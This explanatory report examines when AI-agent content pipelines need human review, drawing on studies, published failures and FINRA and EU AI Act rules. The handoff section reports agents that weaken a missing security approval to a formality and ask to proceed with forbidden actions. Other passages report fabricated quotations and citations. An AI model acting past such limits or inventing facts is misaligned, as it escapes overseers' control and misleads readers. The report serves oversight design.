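# Human review of AI-agent content pipelines: when automated checks can replace it and when they cannot

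## How a content pipeline works and where a person can check it

A content pipeline is a series of steps that turns a request into published or filed content, with AI agents doing most of the work. An agent is an AI model that has a task, instructions and tools, such as web search or database access, and passes its output to the next step. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. Companies now use these pipelines for adverts, product descriptions, notices to suppliers and production records. The golf organisation PGA TOUR has agents that research, create, validate and publish its coverage, according to *Accelerating sports content creation using agentic AI* by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

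A pipeline writes faster than people can read. Having a person check every item loses the company much of what it saved by automating, but with no human review, errors go straight to customers, suppliers and authorities. So the company has to decide which items a person must check, which people can check by sampling, and which can go out on automated checks alone. The decision depends on how much harm an error would do, how reliable human and automated checkers are when measured, and what the law requires.

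Two imaginary pipelines serve as examples throughout. One produces marketing copy (product descriptions, search adverts and emails) for an outdoor clothing retailer's shoppers. The other produces supplier notices, production records and shipping documents for a jacket manufacturer that imports fabric and finished goods. These documents go to suppliers, inspectors and other computer systems, which may act on a single number or date regardless of the surrounding text.

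### From request to publication

Suppose the retailer wants a description of a new rain jacket. One agent gathers facts from the supplier's data sheet and the catalogue, then summarises them. A second agent writes a draft from the summary. A third checks the draft and sends it back or approves it, and a fourth fits the text to the shop's page and publishes it. Each agent often works only from the previous agent's output. A fault, meaning an error that should have prevented publication, can enter at any step.

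The gathering agent may start from wrong source data. *PRAISE* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing product descriptions with customer reviews, notes that sellers' descriptions are often incomplete or inaccurate. *CatalogAgent* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines disputes in which sellers objected to values that Amazon's models had approved for its catalogue. The seller was wrong in 76.6 percent of the disputes about fit and 42.9 percent of those about water resistance. An AI agent decided who was right, and the figures cover only disputed values, so the share for seller data in general may be much lower. But when the source is wrong, a description can match it exactly and still be false. An agent can also fetch good data about the wrong thing. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon advert-writing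 system that, given the keyword "Stanley Cup", wrote about ice hockey when shoppers wanted a fashionable drinking cup.

The drafting agent may invent a claim, such as that the jacket contains recycled polyester. This is usually called hallucination, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues define in *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* as content unfaithful to the source input. In the catalogue that Cheng and colleagues studied, the generating model tended to make up model names for phone cases when the listing gave none. Instructing it to return "Not Obtainable" instead, and listing things that do not count as model names, raised accuracy on that attribute from 69.2 to 84.2 percent in their test, so about one value in six was still wrong. Access to the source does not prevent invention either. In a small test in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers contained invented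 content even though the tools had the documents. An invented claim can then become the next agent's input, a problem that *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) addresses, and the text may contain nothing that distinguishes the claim from a fact.

Qualifiers tend to disappear at the handoffs, where text gets shorter. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built 36 scenarios in which one agent hands over to another. They scored how well the handoff preserved the facts the next agent needs and the phrases that limit those facts, such as "not confirmed". A score of 1 means that every limiting phrase survives word for word. Open-ended summaries scored about 0.80 on limiting phrases. A 25-word cap lowered that score to about 0.57, although the facts survived almost intact. The study was about leaks of private information, but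 the same mechanism could shorten a jacket's description from "keeps out light rain" to "keeps out rain". Advertising also imposes length limits. Search headlines in Liu and colleagues' system must stay under 30 characters, and a second model call summarises them to fit. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a related loss, in which a chain of agents presented inferences with the same confidence as stated facts.

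In the manufacturer's pipeline, a qualifier may survive but be weakened. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that must not leave the company because a security approval is missing. The reviewing agent catches this, but the handoff note then describes the approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. When handoffs passed through several rounds of compression, 97.2 percent weakened or lost a requirement of this kind, and 31.9 percent ended in a forbidden action. There were no forbidden actions when the requirement was passed on unchanged. The remedy takes fairly little work. In a separate test on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, Sun and colleagues restored the stop label, the missing condition, the person responsible and the permitted alternative, and forbidden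 actions fell from 85.2 percent to none.

Finally, an agent may edit the text after it has been checked. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them make an edit and then reverse it, so that a perfect model would return the original document. After one pair of edits, the three strongest models scored between 94 and 97 out of 100; after ten pairs, they averaged about 75. These were the leading models of spring 2026, working on documents much longer than a product description, and a single short edit today should do less damage. But the order of the steps matters whatever the model, because if the publishing agent shortens the text after the check, no checker has examined the version the customer gets.

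### What an automated checker can catch

An automated checker is any step that passes or flags an item without a person involved. The errors it can catch depend on what it compares the text with.

A fixed rule compares the text with a pattern. For example, Liu and colleagues' system rejects any advert containing "sale", "discounts" or "clearance", because such words could mislead shoppers about the price. Such a rule is fast and gives the same result every time. But it doesn't interpret meaning, so "never cheaper than today" would pass, and it can't check whether the text it allows is true.

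A database lookup compares particular claims with stored records. *Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a review agent at the Indian online retailer Flipkart that retrieves each product's structured data and checks every specification claim in the text against it. This works for a weight or a battery type, but it fails where the record is wrong, and it cannot check a claim that has no matching field, such as "ideal for long hikes". Advertising claims also need some preparation before they can be looked up. AWS's *Medical Legal Regulatory Review Orchestration with AI Agents on AWS* presents a system for medical promotion in which one agent joins a headline such as "Change your life" to the product name and the illness mentioned elsewhere on the page before another agent searches a database of approved claims.

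A pipeline can check claims that do not fit into fields by comparing them with a source text. AWS offers such a check, which needs a reference source and the user's query, according to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. Krishnan's *Scaling content review operations with multi-agent workflow*, written for AWS, presents three agents that review technical blog posts. The first lists the claims in a post that are likely to go out of date, with each claim's type, location and time sensitivity. The second writes a search query for each claim, fetches the current AWS documentation, and labels the claim current, partially obsolete or fully obsolete, with the evidence attached. The third turns these findings into suggested edits and a report for the blog team. In AWS's example, a post describes a service as available in only two regions, but the documentation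 lists at least eight, so the second agent labels the claim "partially obsolete".

In that design, the verifying agent never checks a claim that the scanning agent leaves off its list. AWS gives no error rates for the design. Like any comparison with a source, it can show that a claim agrees with the documentation, but not that the documentation is right.

The fourth kind of checker is the LLM judge, a large language model that assesses text against written criteria. It can assess things that no rule or record covers, such as whether an advert fits the search or a headline is exaggerated. Its results depend heavily on its input. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 400 answers containing 562 errors that people had marked. The judge found 40 percent more of the errors when it was given the source text, though only under the more lenient of two methods for matching its complaints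 to the marked errors. Many such errors contradict the source but not the rest of the answer, so a judge given only the answer has little evidence of them.

In Liu and colleagues' study, better inputs instead saved human time without catching more faults. Their judge wrongly flagged 35.4 percent of all adverts when given only the keyword and the advert. Adding product data cut this to 18.6 percent, and adding a criterion for the advert's specificity cut it to 8.9 percent. The share of adverts wrongly passed stayed at about 1.5 percent.

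A judge can also repeat the writer's mistake. Cheng and colleagues describe leggings with a small zipped pocket. The writer model gave their closure type as "zipper" and the judge agreed, although the leggings are pull-on. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that when a judge with no reference to work from fails in this way, nothing in its verdict shows that the verdict is unreliable.

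### Counting faults

Liu and colleagues' figures allow a small count that fixes the basic terms. People judged 150,000 adverts and rejected 2.79 percent of them, and the automated checker, rules and LLM judge together, assessed the same adverts. Scaled down to 1,000 adverts and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Checker passed | Checker flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (people rejected) | 15 | 13 | 28 |
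| Sound (people accepted) | 883 | 89 | 972 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

The fault rate is the share of items that are faulty before any check, here 28 in 1,000, or 2.8 percent. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that a checker passes, here 15 of 28, or about 55 percent on the unrounded figures. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that a checker flags, here 89 of 972, or about 9 percent. Of the 898 adverts that passed, 15 are faulty, so the leftover fault rate is 1.7 percent.

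Liu and colleagues report 89.57 percent agreement with human reviewers, but a checker that passed every advert would have agreed with them 97.21 percent of the time. Because so few adverts were faulty, agreement mostly reflects how the checker treated sound ones, and the miss rate has to be considered separately. Human reviewers also pass faulty items and flag sound ones. The verdicts used for this count contain such errors, so the true rates may differ somewhat.

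### Where a person can step in

A person can act before the pipeline writes anything, by approving its inputs: the brief, the list of permitted claims, the template. This takes one review per campaign or product line, however many items the pipeline produces. Liu and colleagues tested their system against adverts made from templates with a gap for the keyword, and one approval of such a template covers every advert made from it. The templated copy was duller, however, and the system's keyword-specific adverts drew 8 percent more clicks on mobile devices and 9 percent more on desktop computers.

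Approving inputs is also the easiest way to catch wrong source data. The human rejection rate fell from 15 percent to 2.79 percent when Liu and colleagues changed where their system got its product information, although the two tests used different numbers of keywords and the team had also revised its prompts. Approving inputs does not stop later agents from inventing, dropping or altering information.

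Item-by-item review, in which a person examines every item before it goes out, can in principle catch any fault. AWS's *Scaling medical content review at Flo Health with Amazon Bedrock* describes a health-app company where a reviewer decides on each line before the software updates the content system. Human review is slower and more expensive than automated evaluation, which Liu and colleagues put at 1/200 of the cost and 1/42 of the time. AWS says a piece of medical promotional material takes 15 days on average to clear review. In a proof of concept, AWS's agents for that work found over 70 percent of the issues, and AWS leaves the final decision to qualified experts.

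The errors a reviewer catches depend on the material the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only the finished text will notice an awkward sentence but will probably accept a plausible fabrication. Amazon lets sellers review, edit and approve each AI-written listing before they submit it, and AWS's *Going beyond AI assistants* reports that sellers accept nearly 80 percent of drafts with minimal edits. This rate is weak evidence of accuracy because it includes any drafts that sellers accepted without reading.

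In sampling, a person reviews a randomly chosen share of the items, and the company controls the cost through the sample size. Liu and colleagues give the example of drawing 1,000 keywords for human review from a daily digest of 20 million, or one in 20,000. At that rate, reviewers will almost certainly miss a fault in a single advert but have a good chance of finding one that affects a whole category. Liu and colleagues also tried deliberately choosing doubtful or varied cases, which helps refine a checker, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the fault rate.

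Escalation sends an item to a person when a rule requires it or a checker is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* proposes a judge that first relies on its training, looks up evidence if it is unsure, and flags the item for human review if it is still unsure. The reviewer's workload depends largely on the number of false alarms. In the count above, a person would receive 102 of the 1,000 adverts and find 13 faulty, about one in eight. The 15 faulty adverts that the checker passed would never reach that person. There can also be too many items for people to review. Cheng and colleagues identified 4.89 million catalogue values on which the generating and evaluating models disagreed, and they gave a sample of these to another AI agent.

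Correction after publication costs little per item and can draw on information that nobody had earlier. Customers who own the jacket know whether it leaks, and *PRAISE* extracts such facts from their reviews and marks where the description omits or contradicts them. AWS's three-agent blog review also works at this stage, on published posts that have gone out of date. This is the only one of the five places where readers have already seen the fault. The retailer can change a web page in minutes, though some customers will have bought the jacket by then. The manufacturer may discover a wrong batch number in a production record only after the jackets have shipped, and then it has to trace them as well as correct the record.

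## Rating the harm an error would do

A company should rate the harm an error would do before it looks at how often its pipeline makes one, because the same leftover fault rate can be acceptable for one kind of content and reckless for another. At the 1.7 percent in the count above, a retailer's 1,000 slogans would include about 17 bad ones, while 1,000 safety warnings would include about 17 that could hurt someone. A measured rate becomes useful once somebody has decided how low it needs to be. Rating harm first also keeps a good test score from influencing the harm rating.

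### Five questions to ask about an error

The reviewer takes one claim, assumes it is wrong in the worst plausible way, and answers five questions. The boundaries in this table are examples, and each company needs to set its own.

| Question | Mild | Moderate | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the worst plausible result? | Annoyance or a small refund | A loss of money, work or reputation that the party can recover from | Injury, or a loss the party cannot recover from |
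| How many people would act on the claim? | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Can the company undo the result? | Fully, within a day | Partly, or at some cost | No |
| How soon would anyone notice? | Within a day | Within a month | Later or never |
| Could the person harmed spot the error? | At a glance | By checking something at hand | Only with information they lack |

The reviewer first rates the harm low, medium or high according to its severity, then raises the rating one level if at least three of the other four answers are in the "bad" column. If the law requires a person to check an item, a person must check it whatever the rating.

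The severity question is about the worst plausible result of an error, not the average one. Most people who read a wrong allergy warning have no allergy and come to no harm, so an average would hide the harm to people who have one. A result is plausible if it could happen when someone acts on the claim in an ordinary way and nothing unrelated goes wrong. The harmed party may be a customer, a supplier or the company itself.

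An error's reach depends on how many people would act on the claim, which may be far fewer than the number who read it, and on whether the error repeats. An agent that misreads one data sheet gets one product page wrong, but a mistake in a template affects every page made from it.

Undoing the result is different from correcting the text, which does nothing for a customer who has already relied on the old version.

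An error does more harm the longer it takes someone to notice and correct it. If 1,000 people a day act on a wrong claim, it affects 1,000 people when corrected after one day and 49,000 when corrected after seven weeks. In 2026 the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation and corrected it more than two weeks later (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). Some errors stay in place much longer. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, which found fabricated references in 2,810 of them. Publishers had not responded in 98.4 percent of those cases. The auditors suspect language models but do not rule out other causes.

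The harm an error does also depends on whether the person affected could spot it, because a reader who notices a mistake can avoid acting on it. Futurism describes a menu entry on the food-delivery app Zomato that was so obviously wrong that Reddit users joked about it. The entry was still online when Futurism wrote about it, but it was unlikely to mislead a diner. Fabricated references are much harder to recognise because they fit the paper's subject and often name real researchers. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz, says that an AI tool put a fake citation into one of his papers. It got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

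### Why the rating belongs to the claim

Suppose the outdoor retailer also sells an oat bar for hikers, and the pipeline writes, "A chewy oat and honey bar that fits in a jacket pocket." If the bar is crumbly, the worst result is a disappointed customer and a small refund. Thousands of people may buy it, but they find out at the first bite and the retailer can repay them, so the error is rated low for harm.

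Now suppose the agent adds "Nut free" to the description. The supplier's data sheet said "no nuts in the recipe; made in a factory that handles almonds", but the second half was lost when the sheet was summarized. The rest of the description is unchanged, but the answers to the five questions are very different.

The worst plausible result is now anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. It can happen without unusual carelessness. Fortune (2025) reports that California state senator Caroline Menjivar, who is severely allergic to most nuts and fruits, has gone to hospital several times after eating an allergen by accident.

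Most shoppers have no nut allergy, so fewer people would act on this claim than on the word "chewy". But the people who do act on it are the ones it can hurt, and some of them may choose this bar because of it. The number might be a few dozen, which counts as moderate in the table.

The retailer cannot undo an allergic reaction. Even correcting the text may take longer than expected, because the description may also have gone to online marketplaces and printed catalogues. Food On Demand describes the same difficulty for restaurants in California, which have to update allergen information by hand everywhere their menus appear, including other companies' delivery platforms.

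The error could go unnoticed for a long time. Most customers would eat the bar safely and have no reason to complain, so the first sign might be an injury.

A customer with an allergy might spot the error by reading the packet, if it carries a warning about almonds. The warning gives real protection, although the words "nut free" also give the customer a reason not to look for it. The rating is therefore moderate for the wrapped bar, but bad if the retailer sells the bar unwrapped in a shop café, where the customer has no packet to check.

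The claim's severity is enough to rate it high, so the uncertainty about reach and packaging doesn't change the rating. A company that rated all product descriptions as one type of document would have given both versions the same low rating.

Rating by claim requires a person or agent to list the claims first. The list should also include statements that the item should make but doesn't, because an ingredient list that leaves out almonds can do the same damage as a false "nut free" label. The whole item then takes the rating of its most serious claim, though a person needn't read all of it closely. In the oat bar's description, a reviewer could compare two words with the data sheet and leave the rest to the automated checks.

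### Three published failures

In each of these cases from 2025, a check or a policy existed on paper and AI-written faults went out anyway.

Deloitte's Australian firm had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind Australia's automated welfare penalties. Its final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that do not exist, one of them on five different pages. According to CFO Dive, it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte explained in a letter, released under freedom of information in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), that just before issuing the report the team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff trained to check AI output against its sources reviewed this output and corrected some errors but missed others.

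That account makes the failure look like an imperfect check. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive went further in an apology, accepting that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). The task itself may have contributed, because formatting citations sounds like clerical work and a team that rates the task will probably give it little attention. Rating the claims instead would show the team that each citation asserts that a work exists and supports the text.

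An academic found the errors in Deloitte's report and told a journalist. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, the journalist contacted the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include a demand that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid this sum, more than a fifth of the contract's value, and had to produce a corrected report, though the findings and recommendations stayed the same.

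The second failure was a reading list in "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide that the Chicago Sun-Times distributed on 18 May 2025. The list credited real novelists with novels they had never written, and more than half of its books were fake, according to Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. Nobody checked the list before publication, because each party relied on someone else to do it. The freelance writer had used AI for research without checking the results. His client, the content distributor King Features, had a strict policy against using AI to create material. The Sun-Times had no editorial review for such inserts. A vice-president of its parent organisation told 404 Media, in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that the paper had wrongly assumed the supplier would have an editorial process.

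A reader who went looking for one of the novels lost a little time, but the publishers and the writer lost more. CBS News reported that King Features dropped the writer and that the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition. Both newspapers that had used the guide removed it from their digital editions but could not recall the printed copies. The chief executive of the Sun-Times's parent organisation wrote that the paper had become "the poster child" for AI going wrong, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The severity question therefore has to cover the company's own losses, because the list would have looked almost harmless to a reviewer who considered only readers.

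The same guide also shows that a document's general character can mislead editors about which checks it needs. It included an article about hammocks, a subject on which few editors would expect to need a reference check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the other newspaper that carried the guide, relayed 404 Media's finding that the article's journal references were apparently fictitious or impossible to verify.

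The Washington Post's case is different because its check found the problem before release. In December 2025 the newspaper released an app feature that used AI to make a personal news podcast for each listener. Within 48 hours, staff had found invented and misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). In three rounds of internal tests before the release, between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts had failed (Tani, 2025, *‘Iterate through’*). Testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so the figures probably overstate the share with serious faults. But the review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much.

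The product team recommended release anyway, with a label warning of possible errors. It regarded such errors as a normal part of testing a new feature, while some in the newsroom considered them serious enough to justify firing a human journalist. Tani reports no financial loss. The known harm was to the paper's reputation and to the newsroom's trust in the product. Personal podcasts are also hard to correct. Each script may reach only one listener, so an error can appear in thousands of slightly different versions without any editor hearing it.

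All three cases involved invented quotations, references or, at the Sun-Times, books. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica also retracted an article with AI-fabricated quotations. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says that publication violated its written policy. A claim that a named person said something, or that a named work exists, is usually easy to check against its source, so a company can put such claims on its list from the start.

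These cases are a biased sample of failures, because they became public only when an outsider or an employee could recognise the fault and had a reason to report it. An error in a product's fibre content or delivery date may never be reported in the news, so a company that learns only from news stories will give embarrassing errors too much weight compared with errors that go unnoticed.

### Testing the published schemes

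Several technology companies publish schemes for deciding when an agent needs human approval. A scheme is useful if two reviewers who apply it separately to the same claim reach the same rating.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without a person, medium-risk actions go ahead with notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. AWS recommends encoding the tiers as software rules that apply before the agent can act, which makes enforcement consistent. But the guidance doesn't define low, medium or high risk, so the classification depends on the reviewer.

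Two careful people could easily disagree about whether "nut free" needs approval. One lets it through because an edit to a web page is reversible, while the other requires approval because an allergic reaction is irreversible. Both have followed the guidance, but one rated the action and the other rated its result. A strict reader would also send every marketing email for approval, even one that only announces a new colour, because nobody can recall an email once it has gone out.

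Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, offers a similar scheme in *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*. High-risk or irreversible work needs prior approval, a person monitors medium-risk work, and low-risk work is left to later audits and spot checks. The scheme improves on AWS's guidance by naming some actions that need approval, such as deletions and changes to live systems. Reviewers will rarely disagree about whether an action is a deletion. However, the examples concern software and give little help with rating a sentence in a product description. Atlassian also describes low-risk work as work where review "would cost more than it saves". A reviewer can't judge that without knowing how often errors occur and how many a person would catch, so the harm rating would depend on the accuracy figures it was supposed to guide.

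For marketing tasks, Cognizant, a technology-services company, asks how visible the consequence would be to a customer, whether the decision depends on context the system lacks, and whether the outcome can be reversed quickly and cheaply. Tasks that are low in visibility, well understood and easy to reverse are good candidates for an agent, while those at the other extreme need a named person. The question about context is a useful addition because an accurate advert can still appear on the wrong day.

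The visibility question could mislead a reviewer about the oat bar, because customers would not notice the error until one of them had a reaction. A reviewer who takes "visible" to mean "noticeable" would count the hidden error as a reason for less human control, when it should be a reason for more. Cognizant's two groups also do not cover mixed answers, such as a false safety claim that few customers see but whose effects are permanent.

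So all three schemes direct reviewers to the right things, but none would reliably lead two reviewers to the same rating. Written boundaries like those in the table should help, and the company can test them with little effort by having two people separately rate the same 50 claims from real content and compare their answers. Where they disagree, they find which question caused the disagreement, rewrite its boundary and add the disputed claim as an example.

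Some disagreements come from the raters' own interests, and better definitions will not remove them. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its errors could have no "material adverse impact" on certain matters listed in the contract. The client department wrote that the same errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. The two were answering somewhat different questions, but each answer also suited the party that gave it. The Washington Post's newsroom and product team split in a similar way. A company can reduce this problem by having someone outside the team that owns the pipeline also rate the claims, and by using the higher rating until the two raters agree.

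### The objection that ratings are guesses

One fair objection is that this method makes guesswork look rigorous. Nobody at the retailer knows how many customers with allergies would rely on two words in a description, and they still won't know after filling in a three-column table.

Sorting claims into three groups takes much less knowledge than predicting losses. Suppose the retailer sells 5,000 oat bars and estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 buyers would have a nut allergy and rely on the false claim. The expected number of people at risk is then between 0.5 and 50. The rating is high at both ends of that range because the worst plausible result is a life-threatening reaction. If the word "chewy" is wrong, anywhere from one to 5,000 customers could be disappointed, and the rating is low throughout. Better estimates would help the company put a money value on the harm, but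 they would not move either claim to another group.

The worst-case method also has a weakness, because a reviewer with enough imagination can connect almost any claim to a death. A jacket described as waterproof might leak, and its owner might get lost in the mountains and die of cold. If every claim gets a high rating, the company is back to having a person check everything. The limit on what counts as plausible is meant to prevent this. Getting wet follows from wearing a leaky jacket in the rain, while getting lost is a separate misfortune. Applying the limit still takes judgement, because a retailer that sells the jacket for winter mountaineering should expect its customers to be far from shelter.

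The objection still holds for such borderline claims. If a claim about an ordinary rain jacket is wrong, one reviewer may expect a small refund and another a ruined holiday, so the rating could be low or medium. The retailer can use medium for now and check its returns and complaints after a rainy season.

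## Finding out where the law requires a person

Before deciding how to check each type of content, a company needs to know its harm rating and whether the law requires a person to review it. Laws deal with human review in three ways. An approval rule forbids publication until a particular kind of person has approved the text. A review exception lifts some other duty, such as adding a label, if a person has properly examined the text. Liability rules hold the company responsible for a false claim, whoever or whatever wrote it. They generally don't set a review procedure, and checking the claim beforehand is at best a partial defence.

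If the law requires a person to approve the content, an automated checker can help the reviewer but cannot replace them, however accurate it is. If the law waives another duty for content that a person has reviewed, the company can choose between paying for review and accepting that duty. If only liability rules apply, the company can choose its own checks, and the harm rating and measured error rates should guide the choice.

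### Approval before publication: US broker-dealers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees U.S. broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Its Rule 2210 divides their written communications with the public by audience, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, correspondence goes to 25 or fewer, and an institutional communication goes only to institutional investors. A registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. The firm can set its own review procedures for correspondence and institutional communications.

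A principal is an individual who holds the appropriate registration, as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains. The principal works for the broker-dealer, not for FINRA. Software cannot hold the registration, so an LLM judge cannot give the approval even if it misses fewer faults than the principal.

The duty to get a principal's advance approval has exceptions for posts on interactive online forums and for communications that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. A pipeline therefore has to classify its output correctly to send the right items to a principal. For example, an agent's explanation of how bonds work needs no advance approval, but if a later agent adds a closing sentence that recommends the firm's bond fund, the whole article needs approval.

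Counting the audience can be just as difficult. An email that an agent writes for one customer is correspondence, but the same email sent to 26 retail customers in a month is a retail communication. If the agent rewords the email for each customer, the firm will need legal advice on whether it has sent one communication or 26. FINRA acknowledges that firms find the approval duty hard to apply to AI-generated text, partly because the standard depends on how widely they distribute the text and whether it recommends or promotes something.

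On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal's prior approval for every retail communication outside the exceptions. Each firm would instead write procedures that determine which categories a principal must approve in advance. FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider:

- the complexity of the product, and how well the firm knows it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the text
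- whether the text makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services
- whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another company
- whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the method of distribution
- any history of problems with similar communications

A firm that no longer reviewed everything in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, monitor whether staff followed the procedures, and keep evidence for FINRA. The standards for content would stay the same. Communications must be fair and balanced, and firms may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

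The factors are sensible but, like the AWS and Atlassian schemes, they come without written boundaries.

FINRA's argument for the change begins with social media, where the approval duty covers static posts but not interactive ones. A static post can arguably become interactive once readers comment on it or share it, and FINRA considers the distinction a poor guide to the risk for investors. It also cites the speed and volume that AI adds. The International Council for Derivative Trading, which issues professional credentials, supports the change. It argues that uniform approval gives a scheduled market commentary the same attention as a solicitation for a complex product (ICFDT, 2026). Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, also prefers risk-based review to a uniform requirement. SIFMA, the trade association for the US securities industry, supported a risk-based and technology-neutral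 approach in a letter of 11 September 2026.

One argument for keeping the duty is that prior approval requires a check before investors can act on the text. Another is that a firm that sorts its own communications by risk has a commercial reason to classify them as low-risk. NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, urged FINRA to keep its rule changes narrow and to put investor protection first. NASAA wrote a year before this proposal, so it wasn't objecting to it, but removing a universal approval duty is not a narrow change.

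FINRA accepts that firms may oversee some communications less closely, but it expects no material loss of protection because the content standards and the firms' responsibility would not change. Misleading text would still violate those standards if no one approved it in advance, but it is unclear how much more of it would reach investors before anyone noticed.

FINRA's filing figures give some idea of how well approval works now. Firms must send certain retail communications to FINRA for review, and a principal must approve each one first. Of the 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025, FINRA found 10 percent noncompliant. If the firms followed the approval rule, principals approved roughly 17,000 noncompliant communications that firms then used. Of the 4,501 that firms filed before use, 24 percent were noncompliant, and about four in five of those came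 from firms in their first year.

These figures do not give the principals' miss rate, because nobody counted the faults that principals corrected or stopped. They also cover only communications that firms filed. They do show that a qualified person's signature does not guarantee a communication is free of faults, though supporters of the duty can fairly say that the results would have been worse without it. A firm that wants to replace the signature needs to compare the new checks with what its principals catch. FINRA says firms can use AI tools in supervision if they vet, test and monitor them, but it proposes no maximum miss rate.

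Collins supports the proposal but asks whether a firm must review every podcast, video or AI-written item to classify its risk, or may rely on sampling. A firm that has to read every item to find the risky ones saves very little. An automated checker could do the sorting, but then a recommendation it overlooked would never reach a principal.

ICFDT asks FINRA to confirm that, for AI-written text, a firm should record who performed or supervised the validation and assess that person's qualifications. ICFDT acknowledges that it issues credentials and would benefit from a rule that gave them weight. Recording the reviewer's name is good practice regardless, because text produced from a prompt, a template and a model has no single author to question.

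FINRA's request for comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA would still have to file a rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before the new standard could take effect. The approval duty therefore still applied in early October 2026, and a broker-dealer that switched to sampling its adverts because of the notice would be breaking the rule. FINRA has also filed a separate proposal with the SEC on performance projections, but it does not remove the duty.

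### Review in place of a label: the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a company to disclose that AI generated or altered certain text it publishes, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The company can skip the review if it makes the disclosure.

The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. The main guidance on this duty is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A company outside the EU is also a deployer if it directs its AI output to people in the EU. A retailer is not a deployer if it only commissions an advert from an agency and does not control whether or how the agency uses AI.

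Only text that a company publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest needs the label. The European Commission treats text as published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, which excludes internal documents and private business correspondence. The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest are relevant to society at large and merit public debate, such as politics, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and AI-altered investor information on a listed company's website. The jacket manufacturer's notices to individual suppliers and its internal production records would normally not need the label.

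Adverts and product descriptions also fall outside the rule, but only if they make no claims on matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Ordinary retail copy does make such claims. "A light jacket in three colours" needs no label, but "made from recycled polyester" is a sustainability claim, and "nut free" on the oat bar concerns both health and consumer safety. The European Commission does not explain whether a claim this short always makes a product description text on a matter of public interest, so lawyers could disagree. Until a court or an authority settles the question, it is safer for the retailer to label such descriptions or have a person review them.

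A review removes the need for a label only if it meets two conditions. First, one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts, or a responsible editor must exercise control over the text, with real authority to approve, change or reject it on substantive grounds. Second, a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission says the public should be able to find that person or organisation's name and contact details easily, for example in a website's terms and conditions.

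Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count as adequate human review, and neither does an editorial policy that is written down but not applied. In one of the European Commission's examples of inadequate review, which closely resembles a content pipeline, one AI system writes the articles, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor superficially checks the grammar before publication.

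Because the Act specifies "human" review, automated review alone does not qualify for the exception. The label's purpose helps explain why a cursory approval also fails. The label lets readers consider the text's origin when deciding how far to trust it. The exception removes that warning because a knowledgeable person has checked the facts and someone is publicly responsible for the result. If the editor clicks "approve" without examining the claims, readers lose the warning without the check that was meant to justify removing it. An LLM judge might find more errors than that editor, but its accuracy does not affect whether the exception applies.

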